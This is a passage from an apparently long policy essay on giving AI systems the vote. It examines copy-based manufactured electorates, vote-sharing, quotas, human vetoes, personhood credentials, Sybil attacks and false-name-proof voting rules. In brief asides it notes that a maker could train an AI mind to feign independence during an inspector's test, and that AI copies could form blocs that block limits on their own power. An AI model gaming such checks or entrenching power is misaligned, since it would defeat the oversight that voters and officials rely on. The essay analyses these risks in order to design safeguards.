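People could also pose as AI agents on Moltbook, the reverse of the usual impersonation problem. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as writing that the site could not distinguish an agent from "a human with a script". A legislature that gave AI systems the vote would face the same problem. If someone registered 4,001 simple programs as AI citizens and filled in their ballots by hand, the election office would need a way to show that no AI system had voted.

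Outsiders could also read and change the open database, which held the keys agents used to prove their identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that someone with an agent's key could post or delete messages in its name. AI voters would need to keep similar keys secret, or a thief could cast votes in the names of thousands of them without copying any AI systems.

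### What carries over to elections

People add easily invented participants wherever entry is open, but a public election would not necessarily register them. The FCC accepted whatever name and address a sender typed. An election office can compare a name with official records, where the student's invented people would not appear. Entry checks seem to help surveys too. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with few suspicious respondents check new members in ways that seem to prevent anyone from signing up many agents. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, would serve the same purpose.

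Most of these cases are also closer to voter fraud than to a manufactured electorate. James could act against Fluent because it had used real people's names without their consent. The podiatry researchers could discard responses from software because they had invited humans. Neither remedy would work against copies that could lawfully vote. Moltbook comes closer because it invited AI agents and let one person register any number of them, but its votes decided only which posts were popular.

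The timing of the FCC case applies more directly to AI voters. Fossett found the identical comments seven months before the FCC's decision, but the repeal went ahead, and the first penalties came more than three years after it. People might likewise notice AI copies before polling day and still fail to stop them from voting.

Fake respondents could also influence whether AI systems get the vote. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, the suspicious responses made the public look significantly more tolerant of AI than the people who took the survey in person. An online poll on AI suffrage could be skewed in the same way, so a legislature that wanted to know what humans thought would do better to send interviewers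 to randomly chosen postal addresses.

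## Rules that limit the number of copies or the weight of their votes

The argument from copying also assumes that no rule stops a manufactured electorate in time (premise 5). Philosophers and forum commenters have suggested several rules that might stop one, all for electorates that do not yet exist. Suppose Nora, the emulated resident of the airport town, supports the airport and makes 999 copies of herself, who support it too. If every copy could vote, the airport would gain 999 of the 4,001 votes it needs. If four residents did this, the airport would still be four votes short of a tie, but if five did, it would win.

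### Dividing one vote among the copies

Under Shulman and Bostrom's suggested vote-sharing rule, a person and all their copies divide one vote among them. Each of the 1,000 Noras would have a thousandth of a vote. If one of them made another 999 copies, she and her copies would split her share, with a millionth each. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, the LessWrong discussion of emulations, pointed out the rule's main attraction, which is that total voting power never grows. So if copies start with the original's opinions, the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

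The commenter would have applied the rule to human children as well. Two parents with three children would share two votes among five people, or 0.4 each, while two parents with one child would have 0.67 each. Few people would accept a smaller vote because they had siblings. The rule seems fairer for copies because, unlike children, they begin with the opinions and memories of someone who already votes.

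Fractions could also reveal how people voted. If the Noras were the only voters with a thousandth of a vote each, and the count in favour was 47,999.37, everyone would know that 370 of them had supported the airport. The Noras could avoid this by voting among themselves and casting one ordinary ballot for whichever side won.

The rule is harder to apply to a mind that was not copied from a particular person. A language model learns from text by millions of people, so no single person is the original with whom it should share a vote. If such minds get no vote, the rule helps only emulations. If each gets a new vote, a buyer can train 4,001 slightly different models to get 4,001 votes. The law could make each mind share its maker's vote, but a company usually has no vote.

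A maker could also hide a copy's ancestry. Nora might change her copies' names, delete some of their memories and register them as unrelated minds. To catch her, officials would need a reliable record of where every mind came from, or a way to infer shared ancestry from how similar two minds are.

Another problem is that deleting copies can transfer their votes to the other side. Suppose 600 of the Noras come to oppose the airport and 400 still favour it, so they cast 0.6 votes against it and 0.4 for it. If somebody deletes the 600 opponents and their shares go to the survivors, the 400 supporters cast a whole vote for the airport. Murdering a human opponent removes a vote without transferring it to the murderer's side.

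The law could let a deleted copy's share lapse instead. The airport would then get 0.4 votes, so deletion would still help it, though less. But Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to replace digital minds often. Under this rule, if each copy made one successor before its deletion and passed on half its share, the tenth successor would have less than a thousandth of the first copy's share.

An opponent of the airport could use vote-sharing against Nora by stealing a copy of her and secretly making 999 more. This would reduce her vote to a thousandth without changing her registration. An exception for stolen copies would protect her, but people who had copied themselves on purpose might then claim that their copies were stolen.

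The rule does the most harm to copies that become separate people. After twenty years, a Nora who had become a scientist and a Nora who had raised a child would each have a thousandth of a neighbour's vote. At first they would have little reason to complain, since both would remember deciding to make the copies. Bradley and Saad's Emma would have a reason from the start, because her maker copied her without asking. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast, Jeff Sebo argues that each copy of a morally significant mind matters as much as the original, just as a twin matters as much as an only child. He attributes the difficulty to a poor fit between such minds and current institutions.

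Unequal votes would also raise legal problems in the United States. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), a paper on how to divide seats in the House of Representatives, rejects giving people different weights of representation as contrary to constitutional doctrine and unpalatable to almost everyone. The paper also objects that nobody could measure the right weights precisely. That objection does not apply to vote-sharing when officials know exactly how many copies exist.

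### Making new voters wait

A waiting period would delay the vote for new digital minds. Human parents can pass on their politics, but they have to wait eighteen years for a child to vote. With the same wait, Nora's 999 copies could not vote in the airport referendum, although all of them would eventually have full votes.

In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, the science fiction writer Eric James Stone imagines an AI that registers to vote eighteen years after someone first switches it on. In *Robots need civil rights too* (The Boston Globe, 2017), Calo asks whether an AI that wants to be president would have to wait until it was 35, even if it had an adult's consciousness from the start.

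Some commenters in *Ideas wanted* hoped that a shorter wait would be enough, because the copies would develop opinions of their own. But one noted that people could design emulations that never diverge, and another expected families of emulations to vote together even more reliably than human families do. A wait would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging just after it.

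A rule requiring copies to show that they had changed would be easy to cheat. A commenter's deeper objection was that if the government decides how copies must differ from the original so that they vote differently, it might as well cancel the vote and set the policy itself.

Waiting also costs money if the law requires a copy to keep running. At the $300 a year estimated earlier for a copy on rented chips, eighteen years would cost $5,400, or $21.6 million for 4,001 copies. If the cost fell 13-fold every year, each copy would cost about $325 in total, almost all of it in the first year. The true figure would probably be in between. Much of the recent fall in the cost of AI came from better models, and a copy that switched to a new model might no longer be the same voter.

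If a mind had to wait eighteen years before it could vote, the law would have to measure the wait in calendar time. Otherwise, a mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human could complete the wait in less than a week. But measured in calendar time, that mind would experience the wait as 18,000 years.

A company could also plan ahead by making 4,001 copies every year. After eighteen years it would gain 4,001 voters annually, and it could tell them how to vote once it knew what was on the ballot, a power parents don't have over grown children. A waiting period therefore delays a manufactured electorate without limiting its size. The delay is still valuable because, while it lasts, only humans and any digital minds that already had votes could decide what to do about the waiting copies.

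### Permits, quotas and bonds

A legislature could limit the creation of digital minds instead of their votes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes, and suggest that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or that the government might ration birth permits by quota. Similar rules could apply to digital minds.

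A bond that covered ten years of computing might cost $3,000 per copy, so Nora would need about $3 million to make 999. If she got the money back when she deleted them, the bond would cost her only the lost interest, which at 5 percent a year is $12.50 per copy per month. The airport's backers could deposit $12 million for a month and get their 4,001 extra votes for about $50,000 in lost interest, plus the cost of computing. A bond large enough to protect the welfare system could therefore be far too small to protect an election, and it would favour the rich.

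A quota would be stricter. If each resident could make only one copy, Nora's side would gain one vote instead of 999. The copying permits would have to be non-transferable, or the airport's backers could buy 4,001 of them from residents who didn't want a copy.

Makers might ignore the quota, as many parents did under China's one-child policy. The country's 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the policy's limits. Copied minds would be much easier to hide than children because they can be stored on a disk.

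Permits would also interfere with useful work. A company that ran 100,000 customer-service agents would need 100,000 permits, even if none of them would vote. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* compared such licensing to copyright for sentient beings and warned that it would end free software and open hardware. Another thought unrestricted copying was so dangerous that governments should allow only backups that never run. A third objected to any ban because more minds could mean more happiness.

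The right to have children also makes limits on copying legally awkward. Stone notes that since the civil rights era, American courts have been unfriendly to laws that restrict reproduction for particular categories of people. The film director Alex Garland argued that a machine that sincerely did not want to be switched off would have to receive all the rights and consideration that people give each other. Calo, in *What Ex Machina's Alex Garland Gets Wrong About Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society could not grant AI full human rights without radically changing its laws and institutions. Limiting copying is one of two ways to resolve Calo's Copy or Vote Paradox, but it would deny AI a right that humans have.

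A permit could depend on the kind of mind as well as the number of copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes minimum standards for new minds and suggests that governments could ban simulations of living people made without their consent. That ban would make it illegal to dilute Nora's vote by stealing and copying her. The paper also argues that such rules should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, since people are unlikely to agree.

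Carl Shulman says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that a standard for voters might be necessary because a maker could program an AI to vote as the maker prefers. The vote would then, he says, be an "empty shell" for the AI and give its maker power to reshape society. A permit could require that a mind be free to disagree with its maker, but an inspector would have to test this, and a maker could train the mind to disagree during the test.

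### Taking votes from illegal copies

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, which would reduce the reward for making them. For example, if Nora had a permit for one copy but made 999, the law could recognise the first copy and refuse votes to the other 998. Bostrom and Shulman also favour treating minds equally regardless of how they came into existence, but say that equal moral status need not mean equal treatment in every respect.

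Punishing someone for their maker's crime seems unjust. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that disadvantaged some children born outside marriage in claims for compensation for a parent's death. The court considered the law unfair to the children and ineffective at influencing their parents. Restricting the votes of copies made to win an election would probably be more effective, since those votes would be the whole reason for making them. It would still be unfair to any copy that had not agreed to its own creation.

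A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a harsher deterrent, which would transfer the maker's property and legal rights to the illegal copy. Another commenter replied that a person about to be copied has no reason to care whether the original or the copy keeps the rights. The proposal also does not cover cases with many copies. If 999 illegal Noras divided the original's vote and property, this would amount to a vote-sharing rule, and some of them might not have enough money to survive.

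Neither penalty would deter a company that could make illegal copies for reasons other than voting. The government would need to fine the company or prosecute its managers. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that threats against individual members would not stop a group of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so the law might have to target the group's goal or its creators.

Copies could also come from abroad. If Nora made 999 copies in a country that allowed it and they all later applied for citizenship in the town's country, that country would have to decide whether to treat them as illegal copies or lawful immigrants. An ordinary limit on immigration might work better than a rule about copying.

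### Reserved seats and human vetoes

A constitution could fix the combined power of AI voters instead of limiting their number. It could give them a set share of seats, put their representatives in a separate chamber, or let human voters veto their decisions. Countries have tried similar arrangements for humans, but detailed proposals for AI voters are hard to find.

Guaranteeing AI voters a fixed share of the vote could make copying more effective. Suppose they always get a tenth of the total vote in the town's referendums. With 100,000 human votes, the AI votes count as 11,111, however many AI voters there are. At first there are 1,000, evenly split over the airport, with Nora in favour. She then adds her 999 copies, which raises support among AI voters to 75 percent. The airport wins by 56,332 to 54,779. With one ordinary vote per AI voter, it would have lost by 52,500 to 49,499.

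A ceiling would avoid this. AI votes could count in full until they reached a tenth of the total, after which each would count for less. Nora's copies would then fail. But a buyer who could afford enough copies would control nearly all of the 11,111 votes, far more than the 4,000 needed to cancel the opponents' lead. The ceiling would have to be below about 3.8 percent to protect the residents' decision in this referendum.

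A human veto would work better in the airport case. If the plan needed a majority of human voters as well as a majority of all voters, it would fail because the residents rejected it by 52,000 to 48,000. The veto would keep copies from passing new laws that most human voters oppose, but copies could still stop humans from changing existing laws. With 100,001 copies on its side, a company could stop the town from raising the company's taxes, even if every resident supported the rise.

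Officials would also have to decide whether Nora was human. She may have voted as a human until her emulation replaced her, and she might reasonably object to losing her place in the human electorate.

A fixed share of seats can be unfair, as it was in New Zealand. In 1867 its parliament created four seats for Māori, who would have had about 15 in proportion to their population. The number stayed at four until the 1990s. The arrangement guaranteed Māori representation, but it also protected the settlers' majority.

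Zimbabwe's 1980 constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, when white people made up about 3 percent of the population. For the first seven years, only a unanimous vote of that house could remove the seats. Parliament abolished them in 1987, soon after that protection ended. Humans with a reserved share might lose it in the same way if digital minds came to outnumber them.

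In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that humans will need some lasting favouritism because they cost more to keep alive than AI systems. One possibility is an endowment that later governments cannot tax away. That promise would have to last a very long time from the AI systems' point of view, since a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a million years in one calendar year. Shulman would again rely on AI systems designed to support the arrangement.

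Bostrom and Shulman also describe AI systems that could enforce a treaty or constitution permanently. Such a system could protect a human veto, but they note that the same technology could protect a tyrant.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a form of representation that does not count voters. Each conscious being would contribute memories to an artificial leader, and a program would merge duplicates. Nora's copies would add little, because most of their memories would be the same. But whoever decided which memories counted as duplicates would have enormous power over the leader.

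A less ambitious option is to let AI systems argue for their interests but not vote. *Personhood for digital minds is good* compares this to corporate lobbying and considers it acceptable, but warns that it could help groups win favours at the public's expense.

### How the rules compare

The table assumes that Nora obeys the rules, except in the row on illegal copies. A permit allows one copy.

| Rule | Votes held by the 1,000 Noras | What it stops | What officials must know | Whom it may wrong |
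|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-sharing | 1 | Gaining votes by copying a voter | Each mind's ancestry | Copies that have become separate people |
| Waiting period of eighteen years | 1 at first, 1,000 later | Making copies for the next election | When each mind began | Adult minds that must wait |
| Refundable bond | 1,000, if she can pay | Copying by people without much money | Who made each mind | People who can't afford the bond |
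| Quota of one copy per person | 2, because only two Noras exist | Mass copying, if officials can find it | How many minds exist, including hidden ones | People who want more copies |
| No votes for illegal copies | 2 | Illegal copying for the sake of votes | Which copies had permits | Copies made without their consent |
| Ceiling on AI votes | 1,000, reduced above the ceiling | AI voters outnumbering humans | Which voters are human | AI voters above the ceiling |
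| Human veto | 1,000 | New laws that most humans reject | Which voters are human | AI voters whose proposals humans block |

Combining rules would fix some of their weaknesses. A waiting period with a ceiling would give the town years of warning and limit the power the copies eventually gained. Copies could also share a vote for their first eighteen years, after which each separate Nora would receive a full vote. This would be fairer to the scientist and the mother, but Nora would still turn one vote into 1,000 by waiting.

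### Inspecting private computers

A quota on digital minds works only if someone can find them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their main concern is abuse rather than elections. Someone could create, imprison or torture a digital mind without anyone else noticing, so they think society may need an equivalent of child protection services.

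Large data centres would be the easiest places to inspect because they use a lot of power and specialised chips, but the copies needed to win the airport referendum would take up only about a third of a rack. Stored copies would be even harder to find, because the weights of a current open model fit on an ordinary external drive, which uses no electricity when unplugged.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector to reduce the loss of privacy. It would have full access to a computer, look for criminal activity and report whether it found any, then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so owners could check how it worked. In principle, an inspector could examine Nora's computer, report 998 illegal copies and forget her letters and medical records.

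Nora would have to trust that the program on her computer was really the published inspector. The government would have to trust that the inspector had access to everything on her computer, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A short report can also be dangerous if the government chooses what the inspector looks for, because a program that can search for illegal copies could just as easily search for plans to organise a protest.

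The inspectors might be digital minds, and a country could need one for every computer. If those minds could vote, the government's attempt to prevent manufactured electorates would itself create a large number of voters who work for the government.

Much of this monitoring is unnecessary if the law restricts voting but not copying. An election office doesn't need to find a hidden copy that never tries to vote. It could require each digital mind that registers to prove where it came from and when it began, much as a new citizen must produce documents. Forged records would still be a problem, but officials would not need to search every home. A government might still want to inspect computers to prevent cruelty, but it could debate that separately from its election law.

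### Whether a legislature could fix the problem later

Legislatures may need to choose among these rules before copied AI systems can vote, because copies that formed a majority of voters could block later limits. Legislatures often change election law after an abuse, as Delaware's did after the Newark referendum, but companies were not a majority of Newark's voters.

If copies could already vote in the town, 100,001 of them could defeat a new limit on copying even if every resident supported it. If the town's charter required a two-thirds majority for amendments, 50,001 copies would be enough. A supermajority requirement therefore protects whichever rule is adopted first. If the town had put a ceiling on AI votes in its charter before letting copies vote, the copies would need 200,000 votes to remove it over the opposition of every resident, more than the ceiling would allow.

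After copies registered to vote, the legislators whom humans had elected would stay in office until the next election and could still pass a limit before then. To do so, they would have to notice the problem, agree on a rule and be willing to lose whatever support they expected from the copies.

Politicians may not be willing to adopt such rules. *The Census and the Second Law* similarly argues that representatives from small districts would probably not support a proposal to give members of Congress votes in proportion to the size of their districts, because they would lose influence.

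Britain's House of Lords is a closer example. In the winter of 1711–12, Queen Anne created twelve new peers to give her government a majority there for its peace policy. The Peerage Bill of 1719 would have nearly stopped the creation of new peers, but the House of Commons rejected it. Many members hoped to become peers themselves or wanted their families to have the chance. They also objected on principle because the bill would have entrenched the power of the existing peers.

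Research on why governments extend the franchise gives further reason to doubt that AI systems' votes could be limited after they are granted. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Promising higher spending would not have been enough, because the elites could have broken the promise once the danger passed. Votes made the promise credible because they were hard to take back. If a government gave AI systems votes to secure peace with them, it would likewise have to give up much of its power to reduce those votes later.

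In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the elite benefited from a larger electorate, because politicians who needed more votes spent less on favours for a few people and more on public services. This reasoning is weaker for copied AI systems, because if one company controlled most of the new voters, politicians could win all of those votes by doing the company a favour.

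In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that politicians were more likely to support women's suffrage when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for them. A party close to losing power might similarly give AI systems the vote, and oppose any limit on their numbers, if it expected their support.

A party that gives people the vote to gain their support can still lose it. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the Reform Act of 1867, which roughly doubled the British electorate, and lost the next election. A party considering whether to give a million copies of an AI system the vote could first ask one copy how it would vote. The party would take a smaller risk than Disraeli did, provided the copies' makers didn't later change the copies' opinions.

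Shulman is more optimistic about timing. In the interview, Shulman expects AI advisers to warn people if an arrangement would soon leave humans without enough to live on, and expects humans to choose institutions that prevent it. Shulman's example is a basic income paid equally to humans and rapidly copying AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to votes. Good forecasts would help, but they would not make a party give up an advantage it expected to gain from the copies, and the danger is easy to foresee without AI advice.

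There may be plenty of time to act. The median estimate among experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 30 percent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. Support for voting rights would presumably be lower. The experts' median estimate of the chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics was 37.5 percent. Their answers varied widely.

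Shulman also explains how support might grow faster than that. People could train AI companions to imitate dead relatives as closely as possible. An imitation of someone who had campaigned for equality might demand it too, and the family would have strong reasons to listen. A law that limited copies before such campaigns began would not have to take votes away from anyone.

### Rules made too early

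An early rule could also be unjust. Alexander and Caviola warn in AI Frontiers that laws against AI personhood could lock in decisions society later regrets, because such laws are often hard to undo. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many specific, permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's desire to reverse them.

A group excluded from voting cannot vote to end its own exclusion. In a 1959 Swiss referendum, two-thirds of the men who voted refused to give women the vote in national elections. Women did not gain it until 1971, when men approved it in another referendum. An AI system that deserved a vote would likewise depend on humans who might lose influence by granting it.

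A ceiling or a vote-sharing rule is easier to defend than a ban because it lets AI systems take part while their numbers remain uncertain. A legislature could entrench only the principle that nobody may gain power by making voters, and leave details such as the length of a waiting period or the size of a ceiling to ordinary law. But if AI systems could vote on that ordinary law, a large bloc might raise the ceiling until the principle had little effect, so some part of the limit would have to be as hard to change as the principle.

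Courts can also correct an unjust exclusion. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small Swiss canton, refused women the vote in cantonal elections until 1990, when Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ordered the canton to admit them. American laws against AI personhood would make a similar ruling harder. A court could admit AI voters without giving their makers a majority only if a limit on copies was already in force.

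## Proof of personhood and voting rules that resist duplicates

Officials need to know which voters are human to enforce a ceiling on AI votes, and which voters are copies of each other to enforce a vote-sharing rule. Computer scientists have long worked on the related problem of stopping one person from joining an online system many times under false names. Some have looked for ways to check that each participant is a distinct person, and others have designed voting rules that make extra names useless.

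### Why a network can't count strangers

The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft. The name refers to a book about a patient whose psychiatrist believed she had sixteen personalities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files or do calculations for each other. Such a network might keep a file on five computers in case one fails. If the five are actually one computer using five names, the file has no backup.

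Suppose the town holds its airport referendum online and has no list of residents. It could make every participant solve a puzzle that takes an old laptop one minute. But someone with 4,001 times as much computing power could solve enough puzzles in that minute to take part under 4,001 names. Douceur proves more generally that an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant can present *ρ* names. The town can't fix this with a harder puzzle, because that would shut out residents with old laptops.

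The town would also have to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one laptop could register any number of names by solving puzzles one after another. A storage test avoids this problem because the town could keep checking that each participant still held a large file of random data, but the file would have to fill most of the participant's disk.

Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs 100 members to vouch for it, an attacker who has obtained 100 names can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one laptop could get many names approved if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 100,000 members, the attacker could present one name to the first 100, a second name to the next 100, and so on, until 1,000 names each had enough members vouching for them.

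Douceur concludes that a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks in practice unless it relies on a trusted authority. That authority may not be obvious. For example, some networks identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates them. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature, unrelated to those networks, would weaken this check.

Public elections already have an authority, the office that keeps the electoral roll. Without one, Douceur's tests would do little to stop AI copies, because 4,001 copies on rented chips would each have some computing power and could pass without cheating.

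### Votes in proportion to money

Some online organisations count what members own instead of counting people. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds through software, typically give members one vote for each token they hold. Anyone can buy tokens, much like shares in a company. A member with 4,001 tokens has 4,001 votes whether the tokens are in one account or in 4,001, so splitting them among false names brings no advantage.

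Token voting resists duplicate accounts only if votes are proportional to tokens. Suppose a DAO tried to limit the power of rich members by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes, but could get 10,000 by spreading the tokens over 10,000 accounts. The City of London's sliding scale for business votes has a similar weakness. An organisation that can't identify its members therefore can't reliably give small holders more than their proportional share.

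Voting by stake prevents duplicate votes by tying votes to holdings, which can be bought openly. Under this rule, the airport's backers could buy 4,001 votes instead of creating 4,001 voters, and they might need to hold those votes only briefly. In April 2022, someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction and used it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The borrower then passed a proposal to hand over the project's reserves, which cost Beanstalk about $180 million.

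Shareholders also vote in proportion to what they own, but this is easier to defend because they bear a company's losses in the same proportion. The residents of the airport town would have to live with the noise regardless of what they owned.

### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains that blockchain developers used the term "proof of personhood" to distinguish one vote per human from "proof of stake". Adler and colleagues describe a credential that does not reveal who its holder is. It relies on two things they think AI systems can't do: pass as a human offline and break modern cryptography.

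Suppose the town issues the credentials. A resident enrols by showing her passport, and a clerk checks that she has not enrolled before. In one common design, her phone then creates a long secret number, and the town signs it digitally without seeing it. The town knows she has a credential but can't recognise it later.

When she votes, her phone combines the secret number with the name of the referendum to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the pseudonym comes from a number the town has signed and reveals nothing else. If she tries to vote again, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the system rejects the second ballot. At the next referendum she will have a different pseudonym, and nobody will be able to connect the two.

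Adler and colleagues also require that credentials expire or that holders periodically prove they are still the people who enrolled. A referendum would need further proof that each voter was an adult citizen living in the town, which other digital credentials could provide.

The proposal fits online forums better than elections. Adler and colleagues want several organisations to issue credentials, so that none has too much power. Each organisation would give a person at most one credential. With five issuers, someone could have five accounts on a forum, which is much less harmful than 5,000. But if the town accepted credentials from all five, 1,001 supporters of the airport could cast 4,004 extra votes. An election needs one issuer, or several that compare their records. Adler and colleagues consider a single issuer effective against deception but dangerous for privacy and civil liberties.

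### Theft, rental and corrupt issuers

A thief who copied the secret numbers from 4,001 phones could vote before their owners did. Frequent renewal would make stolen credentials useless sooner, but someone who stole them the day before the referendum would need them for only a day.

Renting credentials is harder to prevent because the real holder cooperates. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass a personhood check and then hand the account to a bot. People already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, on bots' behalf for a fraction of a cent each. Since each credential would work only once per referendum, the airport's backers would have to find 4,001 residents willing to rent theirs out. This is ordinary vote buying, but it is easier online than at a polling station, where the buyer can't watch the vote being cast.

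A corrupt issuer could do more damage with fewer people. One official with access to the town's signing key could create credentials for 4,001 residents who did not exist, and the privacy protections would prevent anyone from tracing the false ballots. Auditors might notice if the town had issued more credentials than it had adults, but if 20,000 adults had never collected theirs, the false credentials would not push the total that high. If the town published the names of everyone who enrolled, as many places do with electoral rolls, residents could look for invented neighbours without learning how anyone voted.

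An issuer could also refuse credentials to real people, which would be a nuisance on a forum but would take away their vote in an election.

### World ID and its regulators

World ID is the largest scheme of this kind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government identity document or a visit to an "Orb", a device that scans the iris. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each service using World ID decides which check to require. The choice matters because AI can fake a convincing selfie.

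People can join World without an eye scan, so its membership count is higher than the number of people it has verified. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported that about 26 million people had a World ID in April 2025, but only 12.35 million had visited an Orb. By July 2026, more than 39 million had joined and Orbs had verified more than 18 million, according to a press release from Eightco (2026), an investor in World.

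Axios reported in April 2026 that World had roughly 1.1 million users in North America. Even if all of them were American voters, they would equal less than 1 percent of the number who voted in the 2024 presidential election. World's announced partners include Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign, which want to know that a human is on a call, behind a profile or behind a signature.

Privacy regulators in several countries have objected to World's methods. To enforce one credential per person, the system must compare each new iris with those it has already scanned. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) ordered the Worldcoin Foundation, which oversees the World ID protocol, to erase iris codes from July 2023 to December 2024 that it still kept for such comparisons, once the decision is definitive. If World had no other record of those people, they could presumably enrol again, so the order affects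 the duplicate check that an election would need.

The company says a newer system avoids this conflict because it can verify people without transferring or storing sensitive personal data. Spain's data protection agency quotes this claim in a warning to the company (AEPD, 2026). The company also argued that the strictest rules on biometric data should not apply because it checks whether people are unique, not who they are.

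The agency was not persuaded and asked the company to consider whether a method without biometrics could serve the same purpose (PPC Land, 2026). It also doubted that users fully controlled data they could access only through the company's app. Although the warning was not a fine or a ban, World postponed its return to Spain, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

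Colombia ordered World to shut down immediately, days after the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order. World responded that the Colombian assessment relied on "outdated guidelines and technologies", according to heise's *Data protection violation*.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that Yoti decided to withdraw the app after a €950,000 fine. Existing users could keep it but would get no more updates, and the app could return if a court appeal succeeded. If the town relied on such an app for its referendum, a dispute between the company and a regulator could leave residents unable to vote.

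A government could avoid iris scans by using the records it already has. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, and they cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a similar existing project.

### A rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice

If the town couldn't check identities at all, it might look for a voting rule that never rewarded anyone for casting extra votes. Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that very few rules do this while also treating all options alike and never making people worse off for voting, even if the rules can use chance.

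Every rule that meets these conditions has a fixed probability of picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one, that option wins. If they disagree at all, a coin flip decides between the two.

The reason is easiest to see with two options. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the airport wins with *a* votes for it and *b* against. A supporter who has already voted must gain nothing from voting again, so when *a* is at least 1,

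*P*(*a* + 1, *b*) ≤ *P*(*a*, *b*).

But an honest supporter must not harm the airport by voting, so

*P*(*a* + 1, *b*) ≥ *P*(*a*, *b*).

Both can be true only if the two probabilities are equal. Once the airport has one vote, further votes for it make no difference. The same argument applies to votes against it, so *P*(*a*, *b*) = *P*(1, 1) whenever each side has at least one vote. Since the rule treats the options alike, the airport's probability must be one half when each side has one vote.

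The rule can therefore follow the voters only when they are unanimous. A vote of 52,000 to 48,000 against the airport would lead to a coin flip, as would a vote of 99,999 to 1. Buying 4,001 copies to vote for the airport would still leave the decision to a coin flip, and so would persuading 4,001 residents to support it.

### When each extra vote has a cost

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer's 2008 paper *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* considers what happens if each one has a cost, such as the effort of opening another email account. If winning is worth 1 to each voter and an extra vote costs *c* on the same scale, a voting rule can let a second vote raise a side's chance of winning by up to *c*.

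For two options, the best such rule gives the side that is ahead a probability of

1/2 + *c* × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1, if both sides have at least one vote. If *c* is 0.15, a side that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins with a probability of 65 percent, and a side with a lead of four votes always wins. In general the leader is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2*c*). Few large elections are that close, so Wagman and Conitzer prove that the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows.

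In the town, opponents of the airport lead by 4,000 votes, so they are certain to win if *c* is at least 1/8,000. For a resident who values winning at $1,000, that is a cost of only 12.5 cents per extra vote.

But the rule must also deter whoever cares most about the result. If a developer values the airport at $20 million and extra votes cost $25 each, *c* is 0.00000125. The opponents' 4,000-vote lead then gives them only a 50.5 percent chance of winning.

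The rule can also fail if voters share the cost of cheating. Suppose two people on each side have voted and *c* is 0.15. An extra vote would raise one side's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent, which is worth 0.15 to each of its two supporters. Neither would gain by paying for the vote alone, but if they split the cost, each would gain 0.075.

Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents such deals. When a side already has *k* votes, one more can raise its chance of winning by at most *c*/*k*, because *k* people could share the cost. In the airport referendum, the opponents' chance of winning would be

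1/2 + *c* × (1/48,000 + 1/48,001 + … + 1/51,999).

Even if an extra vote cost 15 percent of the value of winning, this figure would be only 51.2 percent. Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the rule chooses the minority's option at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

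### How large a majority makes false votes harmless

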